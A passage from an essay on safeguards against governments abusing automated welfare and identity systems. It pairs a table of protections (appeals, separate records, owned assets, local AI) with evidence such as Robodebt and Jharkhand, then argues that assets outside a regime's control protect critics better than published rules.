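| Fallback when identity checks fail | Wrongful exclusion in Jharkhand | No, but officials must want it to work |
| Separate records | Losses among petition signers in Venezuela | Yes, to stop secret matching |
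| Hearings and human appeal | Court rulings, including the case that helped end Robodebt | Yes |
| Several suppliers and portable records | Users' easier departure where substitutes exist | Partly, since a government can bind every supplier |
| Exit plans and rehearsals | Existing duties for banks, with few results yet | Partly, since someone must enforce them |
| Assets that people own outright | Land reform, which had other causes and effects | Yes, to prevent expropriation |
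| Unconditional income | Trials that didn't test political pressure | Yes |
| Personal AI on people's own machines | None at scale | Less than the others |

An entrenched regime could publish excellent rules, appoint the judges who interpret them and win the elections that might have changed them. It might still enforce the rules against local officials who steal or play favourites, because it gains from an honestly run programme. Things the regime doesn't run, such as savings, foreign AI assistants or AI models that run on a laptop, would protect its critics better than the rules would. The regime could ban these, but it would then have to block networks and search homes, which is harder than suspending an account.
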